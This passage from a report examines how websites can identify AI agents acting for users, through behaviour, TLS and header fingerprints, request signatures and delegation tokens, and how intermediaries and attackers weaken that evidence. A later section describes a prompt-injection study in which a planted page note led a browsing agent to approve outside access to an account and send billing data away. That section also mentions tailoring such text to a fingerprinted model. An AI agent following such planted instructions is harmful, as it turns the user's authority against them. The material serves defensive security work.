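Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on two of their three tasks and tested it on the third. It scored worst, 0.63, when trained on shopping and the forum and tested on flight bookings. The flight form had date pickers and drop-down menus, so the agents took actions there that were not in the training data. Adding browser settings brought the scores back up to between 0.93 and 0.97. But the researchers say these settings mostly reflect the computer, and the agents ran on the same computers in all three tasks. An airline whose visitors use thousands of different computers would probably gain less from adding the settings.

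A classifier's score for a single model can fall almost to zero when the classifier is trained on different questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier identified Qwen3.5-27B on one set of Wikipedia questions with an F1 of 0.97 after training on similar questions, but only 0.02 after training on the other Wikipedia set.

Classifiers trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, or the reverse, scored below 0.3 on average, so a vendor could not just train a classifier on one site and sell it to the owners of other sites. An airline, for example, could do better by collecting examples on its own pages. Training on both task sets from the same site gave scores of 0.71 to 0.81, about as good as in the original tests.

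**Harnesses.** Lugoloobi and colleagues reran six of the models in Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as screenshots. A classifier trained on Midscene.js visits did no better on Browser Use visits than guessing among the six models (a score of about 0.17), and vice versa. Training on visits from both harnesses brought the scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81.

Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model out of the training data at a time and tested whether the classifier could flag it as unfamiliar. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random visit by the unknown model as less familiar than a random visit by a known one, so 0.5 is chance. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one task set. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to identify when it was in the training data, but when left out it scored between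 0.38 and 0.47 on three of the four sets, meaning the classifier tended to rate it as more familiar than the models it had trained on.

Wang and colleagues' classifier is closed-set, meaning it can only choose among the classes it was trained on, so the airline's records would list a newly released agent as Comet, Skyvern or a person.

Agents are harder to recognise on short visits. Lugoloobi and colleagues' average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Wang and colleagues' behavioural classifier kept improving for about three minutes, which is roughly how long most of their agents needed to finish a task. With browser settings added, it levelled off after about one minute. Kang and colleagues' combined classifier scored above 0.6 after only three requests, mainly because connections and headers are visible from the start. An airline could use connections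 and headers for an early guess, but the evidence that separates Gemini from Claude arrives later, perhaps when the assistant is already paying.

Software updates are the least tested of the changes. Kang and colleagues did not train on one version of an agent and test on another, and they expect accuracy to decline as agents change. Wang and colleagues kept Browser Use and Skyvern at fixed versions but could not do so for commercial products. Most of those stayed stable during the study, though ChatGPT Agent's browser settings changed, probably because OpenAI changed the software. A developer could make such an update without telling the airline.

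Retraining is quick once somebody has the data. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier took about three seconds to train on all 14 models, but collecting the visits for one harness and two websites took about three days and cost 2,890 dollars in fees for the commercial models.

### A model and a harness together

These experiments show that a behavioural classifier recognises a particular model running in a particular harness, on a kind of page it was trained on. Kang and colleagues could separate AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern although all three used GPT-5.4-mini, so the harness affects behaviour. Lugoloobi and colleagues could separate models inside a single harness, so the model does too. But a classifier can't identify the model from its behaviour without knowing the harness, because slow responses, for example, might come from a slow model or from a harness that waits between steps.

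Different products can share a pair of this kind, since anyone can download Browser Use and connect it to GPT-5.4. If Ana's travel company and a ticket scalper both did so, their visits could look alike. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method would put two agents with identical software and decision-making in the same class. And if the travel company switched to a different model, the airline might stop recognising its assistant, even though the assistant's owner, name and purpose had not changed.

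Behaviour therefore helps with only some of the questions in Ana's dispute. It can suggest that an agent made the booking and what kind of agent it probably was, but it can't distinguish Ana's session from another customer's, identify the operator or show what Ana allowed. Behaviour is more useful for checking a claim. If a visitor claims to be a certain assistant but pastes text where that assistant always types, the airline has a reason to look more closely.

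### Evidence from answers, posts and code

A site can also ask an agent questions. *LLMmap* (2024) describes a tool that sends chosen questions to an application and uses a classifier to identify the language model behind it from the answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues cite an accuracy above 95 per cent across 42 model versions. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested the tool on a harder task, tracing 22 modified models back to the models they came from. The tool's first choice was right for 5 of them, and the correct answer was among its top three for 11. The airline would also need a place to ask its questions, such as a customer support chat, because an assistant that fills in a booking form may never answer any.

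On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, researchers had the reverse problem of working out which posts a person had prompted. The agents' software wakes them on a schedule, so Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3.8, 4 and 4.2 hours give about 0.04, and gaps of 1, 2 and 15 hours give about 1.1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3 per cent of those with enough posts to measure) and agents above 1 as influenced by people (54.8 per cent).

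The labels are doubtful. Li had no posts of known origin to check them against, and had to leave out 82 per cent of the agents because they had posted fewer than five times. The main check used an outage after which every agent had to log in again. Most of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, and Li argues that people had to restore the logins by hand, so agents with people behind them returned first. But the paper also contradicts this by attributing a rise in regular posting after the outage to scheduled agents, which it says needed no manual step and returned before people did.

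Irregular posts also have a simpler explanation. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that the software wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default, and the agent then looks at the site and may comment, post or do neither. An unsupervised agent could easily post at uneven intervals. The site also supplies the agents' instructions, and a redesign of these in March halved the number of daily posts, so an outsider who had learned the agents' habits in February would have had to learn them again.

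Coding agents often submit work to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, through their users' own accounts. Each submission, called a pull request, includes a description, the changed code and short messages explaining each step. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier to tell five agents apart using 33,580 of their pull requests, and reported an F1 score of 97.2 per cent. That average gives more weight to common agents, and OpenAI's Codex had written 65 per cent of the pull requests. Claude Code had written only 458, and the classifier missed 43 per cent of them.

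Some of that success may have come from agents naming themselves in their work. Every Claude Code pull request in the data contained a line naming Claude as co-author, because the dataset's builders had searched for that line. In a second study, *AgenTag* (2026), Ghaleb removed such lines, along with links to the tools and mentions of their names. The weighted F1 was still 0.96, but the macro F1, which counts every agent equally, was 0.84. When the classifier used only the text, removing these identifiers cut Claude Code's score from 0.72 to 0.45 but hardly affected Codex or GitHub's Copilot. Copilot has habits that were not intended to identify it, such as starting 97 per cent of its pull requests with a step called "Initial plan".

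The agents' descriptions and messages were much more distinctive than their code, with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.59 respectively in a test with more even numbers of each agent. The second study also found that Codex writes very short messages. The first had concluded that they were long, because whether a message had multiple lines was the best clue to Codex, but that clue worked because Codex wrote so few multi-line messages.

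Ghaleb also tested how well the classifier works over time, which the browsing studies did not do, by training it on the earliest 70 per cent of the pull requests and testing it on the latest 30 per cent. The macro F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.75, a fairly small drop, but the data cover only about seven months and end in July 2025. For agents left out of the training data, the average AUROC was 0.84. Ghaleb considers that good enough to choose pull requests for review but not to decide who wrote them.

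### How many flagged visitors are people?

Ghaleb's classifier also separated AI-written from human-written pull requests with an F1 of 0.89 in a test with equal numbers of both. Most websites have far more human visitors than agents, so at the same error rates a larger share of the visitors flagged as agents would be human.

Suppose 2 per cent of the airline's 10,000 daily sessions come from agents. Its detector catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of people.

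| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 198 | 2 | 200 |
| People | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |

Of the 296 flagged sessions, 98 are human, or about a third. The detector is wrong about only 1 person in 100, but there are 49 people for every agent, so the mistakes add up. In general:

share of flags that are human = (share of people × false-alarm rate) / (share of people × false-alarm rate + share of agents × detection rate)

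If 1 per cent of visitors are agents, and a detector flags 98 per cent of agents and 2 per cent of humans, the share of flagged visitors that are agents is (0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99) ≈ 0.33. Catching every agent would barely change this result. Cutting false alarms to 1 in 1,000 humans would reduce the human share of flagged visitors from about 67 per cent to about 9 per cent.

The false-alarm rate is therefore the number the airline most needs, and the browsing studies are too small to estimate it reliably. Wang and colleagues' best classifier, which used both behaviour and browser settings, made no mistakes in testing, but the test included only about 110 human visits, a fifth of the 546 collected. By a common rule of thumb, if there are no false alarms in 110 visits, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 110, or 2.7 per cent. At that rate the airline would flag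 about 265 people a day along with its 198 agents. The 110 visits also came from students at one university, and the same students may well appear in both the training and the test data. People who use a password manager or a screen reader, or who paste their details from a notes file, might look more like agents than the students did.

So the airline shouldn't rely on a flag alone. With the numbers in the table, if the 900-euro purchase is flagged, an agent is only about twice as likely as Ana to have bought the seat. If the airline asks for confirmation on the customer's phone, a false alarm takes the customer a few seconds to clear up. If it cancels flagged bookings automatically, about a third of the cancelled tickets will belong to people who booked for themselves.

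## Which evidence survives intermediaries?

In two of the three browsing experiments, agents connected to servers that the researchers ran themselves, with few intermediaries. Kang and colleagues' server, for instance, decrypted every connection itself. Ana's booking passes through more intermediaries. The harness sends commands to a cloud browser, the browser's traffic passes through a proxy, and the airline may have hired another company to receive its visitors' requests. Any of these can replace or remove evidence.

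Which evidence survives depends mostly on whether an intermediary forwards the agent's request or makes a new one. When a proxy forwards a request, its headers, signatures and tokens can arrive intact, although the network details change. When a booking service or a second agent contacts an airline for an assistant, the airline receives that intermediary's evidence, and the assistant's own evidence reaches only the intermediary.

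### The airline's content network

Many sites use a content network, a company such as Cloudflare whose servers receive the site's traffic, answer some requests from stored copies and forward the rest. The content network has to decrypt requests to read them, so the visitor's encrypted connection ends there, and the network opens a second connection to the site's own server.

A TLS fingerprint describes the program that opened the connection. On the second connection that program is the content network's software, so the fingerprint would look the same for Ana, her assistant and a scraper. The IP address changes too. The airline's server receives the original details only if the content network copies them into extra headers.

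Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) report part of this effect in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*. In early 2026 they sent scrapers, automated browsers and six AI agents to test sites with different defences, some behind Cloudflare. When a simple scraper without a browser visited through Cloudflare, their server recorded Cloudflare's address instead of the scraper's. They had also switched off stored copies on their sites so that every visit produced a fresh request. An airline that leaves them on may have no record of some visits.

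The script on the airline's page records clicks and typing in the visitor's browser and sends the results back as the contents of ordinary requests. The content network forwards them like any other data, so the record of how the visitor filled in the form should reach the airline unchanged.

### Proxies and VPNs on the agent's side

A VPN or an ordinary proxy relays encrypted traffic without being able to read it, so a website receives the proxy's address but the browser's own TLS fingerprint. Measurements by Fayolle and colleagues fit this. The cloud version of Browser Use reached their sites from 35 different networks and Skyvern from 34, because both send traffic through home internet connections in the United States. Hosting companies owned only 1 or 2 per cent of the addresses. Yet 98 per cent of connections from the cloud version of Browser Use had the same TLS fingerprint, which no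 human visitor shared.

A site that classified visitors by IP address would have classed these agents as home users. Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode appeared to work largely that way in the same tests, since it blocked only traffic from known data centres. When the researchers ran cURL, a command-line download tool, from a university network, Bot Fight Mode let it through even though its User-Agent header contains its name.

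Some proxies do decrypt traffic. An employer that inspects its staff's web use installs its own certificate on their computers, which lets its proxy read each request and open a new connection to the website. If the assistant ran on Ana's work laptop, the airline would receive the proxy's TLS fingerprint, but it would still receive the pasted text and the clicks without pointer movement, because the page's script reports those from inside the browser.

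A test by Kang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much an intermediary could weaken the evidence. They removed the measurements that could reveal the visitor's computer or network and retrained their classifiers. The F1 score fell from 0.74 to 0.71 for connections and from 0.79 to 0.74 for headers, but stayed at 1.00 for behaviour. The loss was much larger for some agents, such as AutoGen, whose header score fell from 0.98 to 0.65. A decrypting proxy would do more damage because it replaces all 36 connection measurements, whereas the test kept 21 of them.

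### What breaks a signature on the way

Meunier and Major put the Web Bot Auth signature in the request's headers partly so that it could pass through servers that decrypt the traffic, which a client certificate cannot do. For example, ChatGPT Agent always reached Fayolle and colleagues' sites from Cloudflare's network, so its IP address pointed to Cloudflare, but its signature headers still identified it.

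The signature survives only if the parts it covers arrive unchanged. The assistant in Ana's example signed the site's name, the method, the path and its own Signature-Agent entry, with these results:

| What an intermediary does | What happens to the assistant's signature |
|---|---|
| Removes the signature headers | The request arrives unsigned |
| Replaces the site's name with an internal server name | The check fails |
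| Rewrites the path, for example /fares to /v2/fares | The check fails |
| Reorders the search terms after the question mark | The check passes, but would fail if the assistant had signed the full address |
| Renames the label in Signature and Signature-Input | The check passes |
| Renames the label in Signature-Agent | The check fails |
| Changes what a form contains | The check passes, unless the assistant signed a digest of the body |

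The two label rows differ because the assistant signs only one of the labels. An intermediary might rename a label to avoid a clash with a signature of its own. Renaming the label in front of the signature does no harm, since that label is not part of the signed text. The label in front of the assistant's address is included in the signed text as "signature-agent";key="sig1", so changing it would require a new signature, which only the holder of the private key could produce. The draft therefore forbids intermediaries from changing that label unless they can sign again.

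Most of these failures would be accidental. Content networks commonly forward requests to an internal server name, which would make the airline's own server reject a genuine signature. Meunier and Major suggest that the content network either preserve the signed parts or check the signature itself and pass the result to the airline through a channel that outsiders cannot write to. In the second case, the airline relies on the content network's check, and an investigator would need the original headers to repeat it.

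The last row is the dangerous one because a change there goes unnoticed. A decrypting proxy that is faulty or has a dishonest owner could change an economy seat to a business seat in the booking form, and the signature check would still pass.

The airline can refuse an unsigned request and ask for a signature using the standard Accept-Signature header. This helps if the assistant had not signed the request, but a proxy that removed the first signature would probably remove the second as well.

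### A cloud browser and two signatures

A cloud browser changes more than a proxy does, since the program that contacts the website runs on a rented machine. Fayolle and colleagues ran Browser Use on their own computers and in the company's cloud. On their computers, it had the same TLS fingerprints as a person using Chrome and reported the computers' 8 processor cores. In the cloud, it had fingerprints that no human visitor produced and reported from 2 to 64 cores.

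A classifier that used only IP and TLS data identified every cloud agent correctly but confused the local ones with one another. It was mostly recognising the cloud agents' infrastructure, so anyone renting browsers from the same company would probably be classified the same way. An airline using it would learn where the browser ran but not whose assistant was using it.

Behaviour on the page also changes, though probably less. The harness still controls whether the agent pastes or types, but its commands cross the internet and wait for a busy rented machine. Even on a single computer, the typing delays that Wang and colleagues measured differed from those in Browser Use's code. Fayolle and colleagues did not record behaviour, so their comparison cannot show how much the cloud adds to this difference.

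Either the operator or the browser company can sign, and the choice affects whom the airline can block. If only the browser company signs, blocking one bad assistant means blocking all of its customers. The draft therefore allows both to sign the same request. In Ana's case the headers might look like this, with dots in place of the times and keys:

```
Signature-Agent: asst="https://assistant.example",
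    cloud="https://browser.example"
Signature-Input: asst=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
      "signature-agent";key="asst");...,
    cloud=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
      "signature-agent";key="cloud"
      "signature-agent";key="asst"
      "signature-input";key="asst"
      "signature";key="asst");...
Signature: asst=:Wm9x...:, cloud=:Q2xv...:
```

The assistant signs first, as before. The cloud browser then signs the request it sends, its own address, and the assistant's three entries. This outer signature must also cover every part the assistant signed, which here means the site's name, the method and the path.

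Without that rule, the cloud browser might sign only the assistant's signature and the list of part names. Someone could then move all the headers to a different request, where "@path" would refer to the new request's path and the outer signature would still pass. Signing the values as well ties both signatures to one request. If the cloud browser has changed something the assistant signed, such as the path, it must sign only its own version of the request and not the assistant's signature.

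The airline has to check each signature separately, with each signer's key, because a valid outer signature doesn't make the inner one valid. When both pass, the airline knows that browser.example sent a request carrying a signature from assistant.example. It doesn't know that the assistant's operator hired that browser company, because somebody could have copied a signed request and sent it through the same company. It also has no evidence of Ana's consent. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification.

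Signing every request with the operator's key is also difficult in practice. The harness typically sends a command such as "click the search button", and the browser composes the request. The page may then trigger dozens more requests, for images and data, that the harness never handles. To sign them all, the operator's software would have to answer a query from the cloud browser before each one, or the operator would have to give the browser company its private key. In the second case, the two signatures would no longer come from independent parties.

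### Model routers and the serving-software test

A model router sits between the harness and the model vendors and forwards each call to one of several vendors, for instance the cheapest at that moment. The airline has no contact with the router and can detect it only through the agent's behaviour, because the address, TLS fingerprint and signature stay the same.

Lugoloobi and colleagues tested a related change, in the serving software that loads a model onto the hardware and returns its answers. Their classifier relied heavily on timing, so they worried that it might be recognising the serving software instead of the model. They ran three open-weight models, GLM-4.6V, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, under two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, with the same harness and tasks.

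| Trained on | Tested on | All measurements | Timing only | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | SGLang | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| SGLang | vLLM | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Both | vLLM | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Both | SGLang | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

The numbers are macro F1 scores, and guessing among three models would give about 0.33. Recognition clearly still worked after the change, though somewhat less well than with training on both programs. Timing held up better than one might expect. The gaps between actions include the time the harness takes to capture the page and carry out each step, so the serving software accounts for only part of them.

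The test covers only three models, two of them closely related, and the researchers did not vary the type of processor or the location of the servers. A router could send one call to a nearby data centre and the next to a crowded one on another continent. It could also switch models halfway through a booking, and a classifier trained on whole visits by a single model might well misclassify the mixture of behaviours the airline would see.

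Routers also add a step to a search through provider records. The vendor's logs would show the router's account, so an investigator who found Ana's session there would have to ask the router's operator which customer had sent the call, and then ask that customer about Ana.

### Tool servers and sub-agents

A tool server carries out particular actions for agents, such as searching fares or booking seats. The agent sends it a short instruction, and the tool server contacts the airline's booking system directly. No page loads, so there are no clicks or keystrokes to record, and the connection fingerprint belongs to the tool server.

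The assistant's signature doesn't help either, because it covers the name of the site the assistant contacted, which was the tool server. If the tool server copied the signature into its own request, the airline would rebuild the signed text with the airline's name instead of the tool server's, and the check would fail. The tool server has to sign for itself or send the request unsigned.

A single product can send requests by more than one route. Kang and colleagues found that 13 per cent of Skyvern's connections had their opening fields in an order that no other agent used, which suggests that a separate program was sending some requests alongside the browser. About 7 per cent of AutoGen's connections had an unusual TLS fingerprint, probably for the same reason.

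Wang and colleagues tested blocking by turning on Cloudflare's AI bot controls and running Claude for Chrome and Comet on their own computers. Cloudflare blocked requests under the names ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, which came from the providers' servers, but the two agents still finished their tasks in the local browsers. An airline might therefore log a blocked crawler and then a booking by what looks like an ordinary customer, with nothing to connect them.

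If the assistant hands the whole search to a fare finder with its own browser, the airline sees the fare finder's behaviour. A classifier trained on the assistant would be little help, since recognition fell to chance when Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the harness. But if the fare finder exchanged its token through Ana's login provider, the chain of names in the new token would still include the assistant.

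That chain breaks when an intermediary uses an account of its own. Suppose the tool server belongs to a travel agency that has a contract with the airline, and it books every customer's ticket through the agency's account. Ana's token goes as far as the tool server and stops there. The airline's record would contain the agency's account, Ana's name as passenger and a price of 900 euros, and several things would be missing:

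- **Her limit.** The airline has no 200-euro maximum to compare with the price. Only the tool server's software could enforce it.
- **The agents involved.** The airline can't tell which assistant asked for the booking, or in which session.
- **Her power to cancel.** If Ana withdraws her permission at her login provider, the airline never asks that provider, so bookings can continue until the tool server checks.
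- **A way to stop one customer's agent.** The airline can suspend the agency's account, but that stops everybody who books through it.

The agency's account must also be able to buy any seat for any customer, so a hijacked assistant that deceives the tool server can do more than Ana's token would have allowed. The agency can recover some of the lost evidence by storing each customer's token with the booking reference. The airline would then depend on the agency's records and its willingness to share them.

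### The user's own browser

When an assistant runs as an extension in Ana's own browser, the browser works like an intermediary, and the airline receives her home IP address, her Chrome's TLS fingerprint and her login cookies. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that a service may be unable to tell such an agent from the customer, and recommends treating a valid session as evidence of control over the account, not as proof that a person acted.

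Tests by Fayolle and colleagues support the warning. Local agents used the same network as the researchers and mostly had the same TLS fingerprints as ordinary browsers. Fayolle and colleagues also note that the Claude extension can inherit the user's cookies. Browser settings add little evidence, since they mostly describe Ana's computer.

Signing is awkward for an agent that runs as an extension. If the operator put the same private key in every copy, any customer could extract it. Giving each customer a separate key would allow the tracking that the draft warns about. The operator could instead sign on its own servers and send each signature to the extension. Wang and colleagues list Atlas and Comet, which both run on the user's computer, among the agents that don't take part in Web Bot Auth.

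Behaviour is the main evidence left. Claude for Chrome still fills a whole field in one step, whoever owns the browser. But the experiments compared visits made entirely by a person with visits made entirely by an agent, whereas Ana may choose the flight herself and let the assistant complete the form. A classifier that gives each visit a single label would be wrong about part of hers, and she is a paying customer. Loosemore recommends controls that don't depend on detection, such as spending caps and a fresh confirmation before important actions.

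### Evidence and intermediaries compared

In the table, "measured" means that an experiment showed the effect, "specified" means that the effect follows from a standard or draft, and "inferred" means that it follows from how the systems work but that case was not tested.

| Intermediary | IP address | Connection fingerprint | Page behaviour | Request signature | Delegation token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
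| Site's content network | Replaced (measured) | Replaced (inferred) | Kept (inferred) | Kept if signed parts stay the same (specified) | Kept (inferred) |
| VPN or relaying proxy | Replaced (measured) | Kept (measured) | Kept (inferred) | Kept (specified) | Kept (inferred) |
| Decrypting proxy | Replaced (inferred) | Replaced (inferred) | Kept (inferred) | Kept if signed parts stay the same (specified) | Kept unless removed (inferred) |
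| Cloud browser | Replaced (measured) | Replaced (measured) | Timing may change (inferred) | From operator, browser company or both (specified) | Kept if the browser sends it (inferred) |
| Model router | Kept (inferred) | Kept (inferred) | Kept with new serving software (measured); changes with the model (measured) | Kept (inferred) | Kept (inferred) |
| Tool server | Replaced (inferred) | Replaced (inferred) | None (inferred) | Tool server's only (specified) | Lost if it uses its own account (inferred) |
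| Sub-agent | Replaced (inferred) | Replaced (inferred) | Replaced with a new harness (measured) | Sub-agent's only (specified) | Kept if exchanged (specified) |
| User's own browser | The user's (measured) | The user's (measured) | Agent's habits remain (measured) | Often none (inferred) | Often none, since the user's login is enough (inferred) |

The "kept" entries for tokens assume that the agent had one to begin with, which few do today.

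### Commits, posts and purchases

Connections and clicks leave traces only in logs, which companies delete after a while. An agent's work can last for years, and people copy it to places that never had the logs. An investigator may then have only the evidence in the work itself.

Code keeps more evidence of its origin than most results of an agent's work. A Git commit, a saved change to a program, contains an author's name, a date and a message. The name comes from the user's settings, so an agent working on Ana's computer normally commits as Ana. Some agents add a line to the message that names them as co-author, as Claude Code did in the pull requests that Ghaleb studied. Proxies and cloud machines don't change that line, and it stays with the code. The line names the product, but not the session or the person who gave the task. If the operator added a session ID there, a programmer who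 found a fault a year later could ask the operator for the matching record.

Programmers often combine several commits into one before adding them to the main version, and a co-author line survives only if the new message includes it. A digital signature on a commit makes later changes to its message detectable, but it doesn't cover the new commit that combining creates. Git can also attach separate notes to a commit without altering it, but by default those notes aren't included when somebody copies the project.

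Some social media platforms label accounts as automated. The label is part of the platform's page, so it disappears when somebody copies a post's text or takes a screenshot. Posting times stay public for as long as the platform shows them, and Li's study of Moltbook used only these times. A scheduling tool would weaken this evidence, because the times would reflect the schedule rather than the agent.

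Ana's purchase leaves the least evidence. Her bank receives the airline's name, the amount and the date, but no clicks, signature or token. If she disputes the charge weeks later, the airline has only what it chose to save. To use the assistant's signature as evidence, the airline needs the signed parts of the request, the signature headers and the public key. It can't rely on fetching the key later, because operators remove old keys from their directories. A saved copy is enough for the airline's own investigation, but the operator could deny having published that key unless an independent party had also recorded the directory.

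The purchase request may not be signed. Meunier and Major let a site save computing time by checking one signature and then issuing a session credential, such as a cookie, for the requests that follow. The airline might then have a signature only for the fare search. Meunier and Major advise that the credential should not outlast the signature or allow more than it covered. An airline that expects disputes would do better to ask for a new signature on the purchase request, with a digest of the form.

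A delegation token or payment mandate that Ana signed would be stronger evidence, because it records her limit and the airline can keep it with the booking. Loosemore also recommends sending the person a receipt for whatever an agent does in their name. With a receipt, Ana would have her own record and would learn about the 900-euro seat on the day of the purchase, when it may still be easy to cancel.

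## Which evidence can be forged, borrowed or removed?

Intermediaries mostly damage evidence by accident, but someone who gains from a wrong identification can deliberately forge, borrow or remove it.

| Failure | What happens | Example at the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Forging | Someone makes false evidence that points to an agent that took no part | A scraper puts the assistant's name in its headers |
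| Borrowing | The agent or its credential is genuine, but someone misuses it | A thief signs with the operator's key, or a web page steers Ana's assistant |
| Removal | The agent shows nothing that identifies it | The assistant visits unsigned, under an ordinary Chrome name |

Cryptography protects mainly against forging. It doesn't show whether the person using a genuine key is its owner, and it can't make an agent sign. A bare name has no protection, as the fake ChatGPT-User requests showed.

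### Forging a signature

A forger can't feasibly sign for assistant.example without the operator's private key, so they have to find a site that checks signatures badly. For example, a server that looks up stored keys by label alone can accept the forger's own key as the assistant's. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key by its address as well as its label.

The signature standard also includes example keys, with their private halves, so that programmers can test their software. If an operator copied one into its directory, anyone could sign requests as that operator's agent, so sites should reject these keys.

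A site can't check a signature when the operator's key directory is offline and the site has no stored copy. If it then admits the request based on the address alone, a forger can get in by waiting for an outage. Meunier and Major say that such a request should go through the site's ordinary bot checks.

### Reusing a copied signature

An attacker who copies a signature doesn't need the key to reuse it. TLS encrypts requests as they cross the network, so the attacker would have to copy the signature somewhere the request is unencrypted, such as a cloud browser, a decrypting proxy or a log file.

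How much the thief can do with it depends on what the signature covers. The draft requires only the site's name and the Signature-Agent entry. Suppose the assistant signs just those at 9:00, with the longest lifetime the draft recommends, 24 hours. The signed text is:

```
"@authority": airline.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://assistant.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
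    created=1796115600;expires=1796202000; ...
```

The signed text doesn't include the page or the action. If a thief attaches the same headers at 15:00 to a request to cancel a booking, the airline's server produces the same text and the check passes. The table compares this signature with the earlier example, which also covered the method and path and was valid for one minute.

| Request that carries the copied signature | Site's name only, 24 hours | Name, method and path, 1 minute |
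|---|---|---|
| Fares to Lisbon, 30 seconds later | Passes | Passes |
| Fares to Oslo, 30 seconds later | Passes | Passes |
| Account page, 30 seconds later | Passes | Fails |
| Cancel a booking, 15:00 | Passes | Fails |
| Fares to Lisbon, 15:00 | Passes | Fails |
| Any request to a hotel's website | Fails | Fails |

The thief would still need Ana's login or a token to cancel her booking, because the signature identifies only the assistant. But the thief would get any special access the airline gives the assistant, and the assistant would be blamed for the thief's requests.

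A nonce, a random value in each signature, could close the remaining gap, because a site that remembers these values will notice a second use. This is hard for a large site. If the airline runs 50 servers, they must share one record, and each must check and update it in a single step. Otherwise, two copies that arrive together could both pass. Meunier and Major let each site decide whether to require nonces. They say that if the record is unavailable, the site should not treat a valid signature as evidence that it is being used for the first time.

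Operators have a small incentive to reuse signatures, because web connections compress repeated headers, so an unchanged signature takes very little data to resend. Meunier and Major advise operators against reusing signatures and against asking users to paste long-lived ones into other companies' tools.

When one agent passes work to another, a thief could reuse the request or the permission behind it. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) tests the two separately and confirms that their nonces are kept in separate records. A site that detects repeated requests could therefore still miss an old permission reused in a new request.

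### Stolen keys

A thief who has the private key can sign new requests to any site, choosing which parts of each request the signature covers and when it expires. Suppose someone steals the assistant's key at 9:00 on Monday, and the operator notices at 14:00 and immediately removes the key from its directory. The airline last fetched the directory at 13:00 and keeps its copy for a day, so it accepts the thief's signatures until 13:00 on Tuesday, 28 hours after the theft and 23 hours after the operator removed the key.

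The draft defines no way to revoke a key immediately, and the protocol gives operators no way to warn sites. Meunier and Major write that only short signature lifetimes act faster than removing the key. But short lifetimes protect only against copied signatures, because someone with the key can keep making new signatures.

The operator could shorten the delay by telling sites to keep its directory for an hour instead of a day, but sites would then download it more often. It could also phone the largest verifiers, such as Cloudflare. An outage would lengthen the delay, because sites keep using their stored copy when the directory fails to load. A site that takes its keys from somebody else's list also has to wait for its publisher to update it.

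Operators can limit the damage from a stolen key by giving each product its own key and directory, as Meunier and Major recommend. A thief who stole the key for a company's travel assistant could not then sign as the company's shopping assistant.

### Addresses that change hands

A fraudster whose address the airline has blocked can register a new domain for a few euros. The draft ignores everything after a question mark in an address, which stops an operator from turning one key file into endless identifiers, but it can't stop anyone from buying more domains. Signed addresses therefore work better for a list of agents to allow than for a list of agents to block.

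An address on a welcome list can change owners. If the assistant's operator closes down and lets assistant.example lapse, the next owner can publish new keys there, and the airline will see valid signatures from an address it trusts. Meunier and Major state that a directory does not show that its operator is the party everyone knows. An airline that gives an address special access should check from time to time who owns it.

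*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out that standards for verifying an email sender's domain reduced some kinds of abuse but did not end spam or phishing, and expects a similar result for signed agents.

### Hijacked agents

An attacker who can't get the key may be able to steer the agent that uses it. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested this with an agent built on Browser Use and running Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5. The test website treated the agent's browser as the user's own signed-in session.

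In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page. An outsider had added a two-sentence note that presented an approval as a necessary step. The note led to a page where a third-party program requested access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish some setup tasks, and the page gave an outsider's web address as the place to send the account's billing data.

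The agent followed the note's instructions in all 73 runs without a defence. With a harmless note instead, it attempted no such action in 92 runs. The attacker never touched the user's password, the session or any key. Hossen calls this a confused deputy, an old term in computer security for a program that uses one party's authority to carry out another party's wishes.

If a travel blog misled Ana's assistant in this way, the assistant's signature and Ana's delegation token would both be genuine, but neither would show that the blog had influenced the purchase.

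Telling the model that only the user's task could authorise an approval helped only a little. When Hossen added this instruction, the attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5. It succeeded in 1 of 10 on an earlier version of the pages, whose code and wording made the outsider's role more obvious. A vendor that tested its defence only on pages like these would overestimate how well it works.

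Results also varied between models. On those more obvious pages, without the instruction, the attack succeeded in all 10 runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4 of 10 with GPT-5.4. Lugoloobi and colleagues discuss how a hostile website could use fingerprinting to recognise a visitor's model and choose the misleading text most likely to work on it.

An operator can misuse its own genuine identity, just as an outside attacker can. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, because authentication doesn't show that a language model is involved. If the airline gave booking assistants faster access, an operator could sign its price scraper's requests with its booking assistant's key.

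### Limits and confirmation

Hossen's most effective defence worked at the website. Before the agent started, the service received a list of what the user's task allowed, such as access for one named program to one named account, and it compared each request with that list. The agent acted on the note in all 70 attack runs, often retrying, and the service refused all 103 of its requests. The service also allowed the action in all 73 runs in which the user had asked for it.

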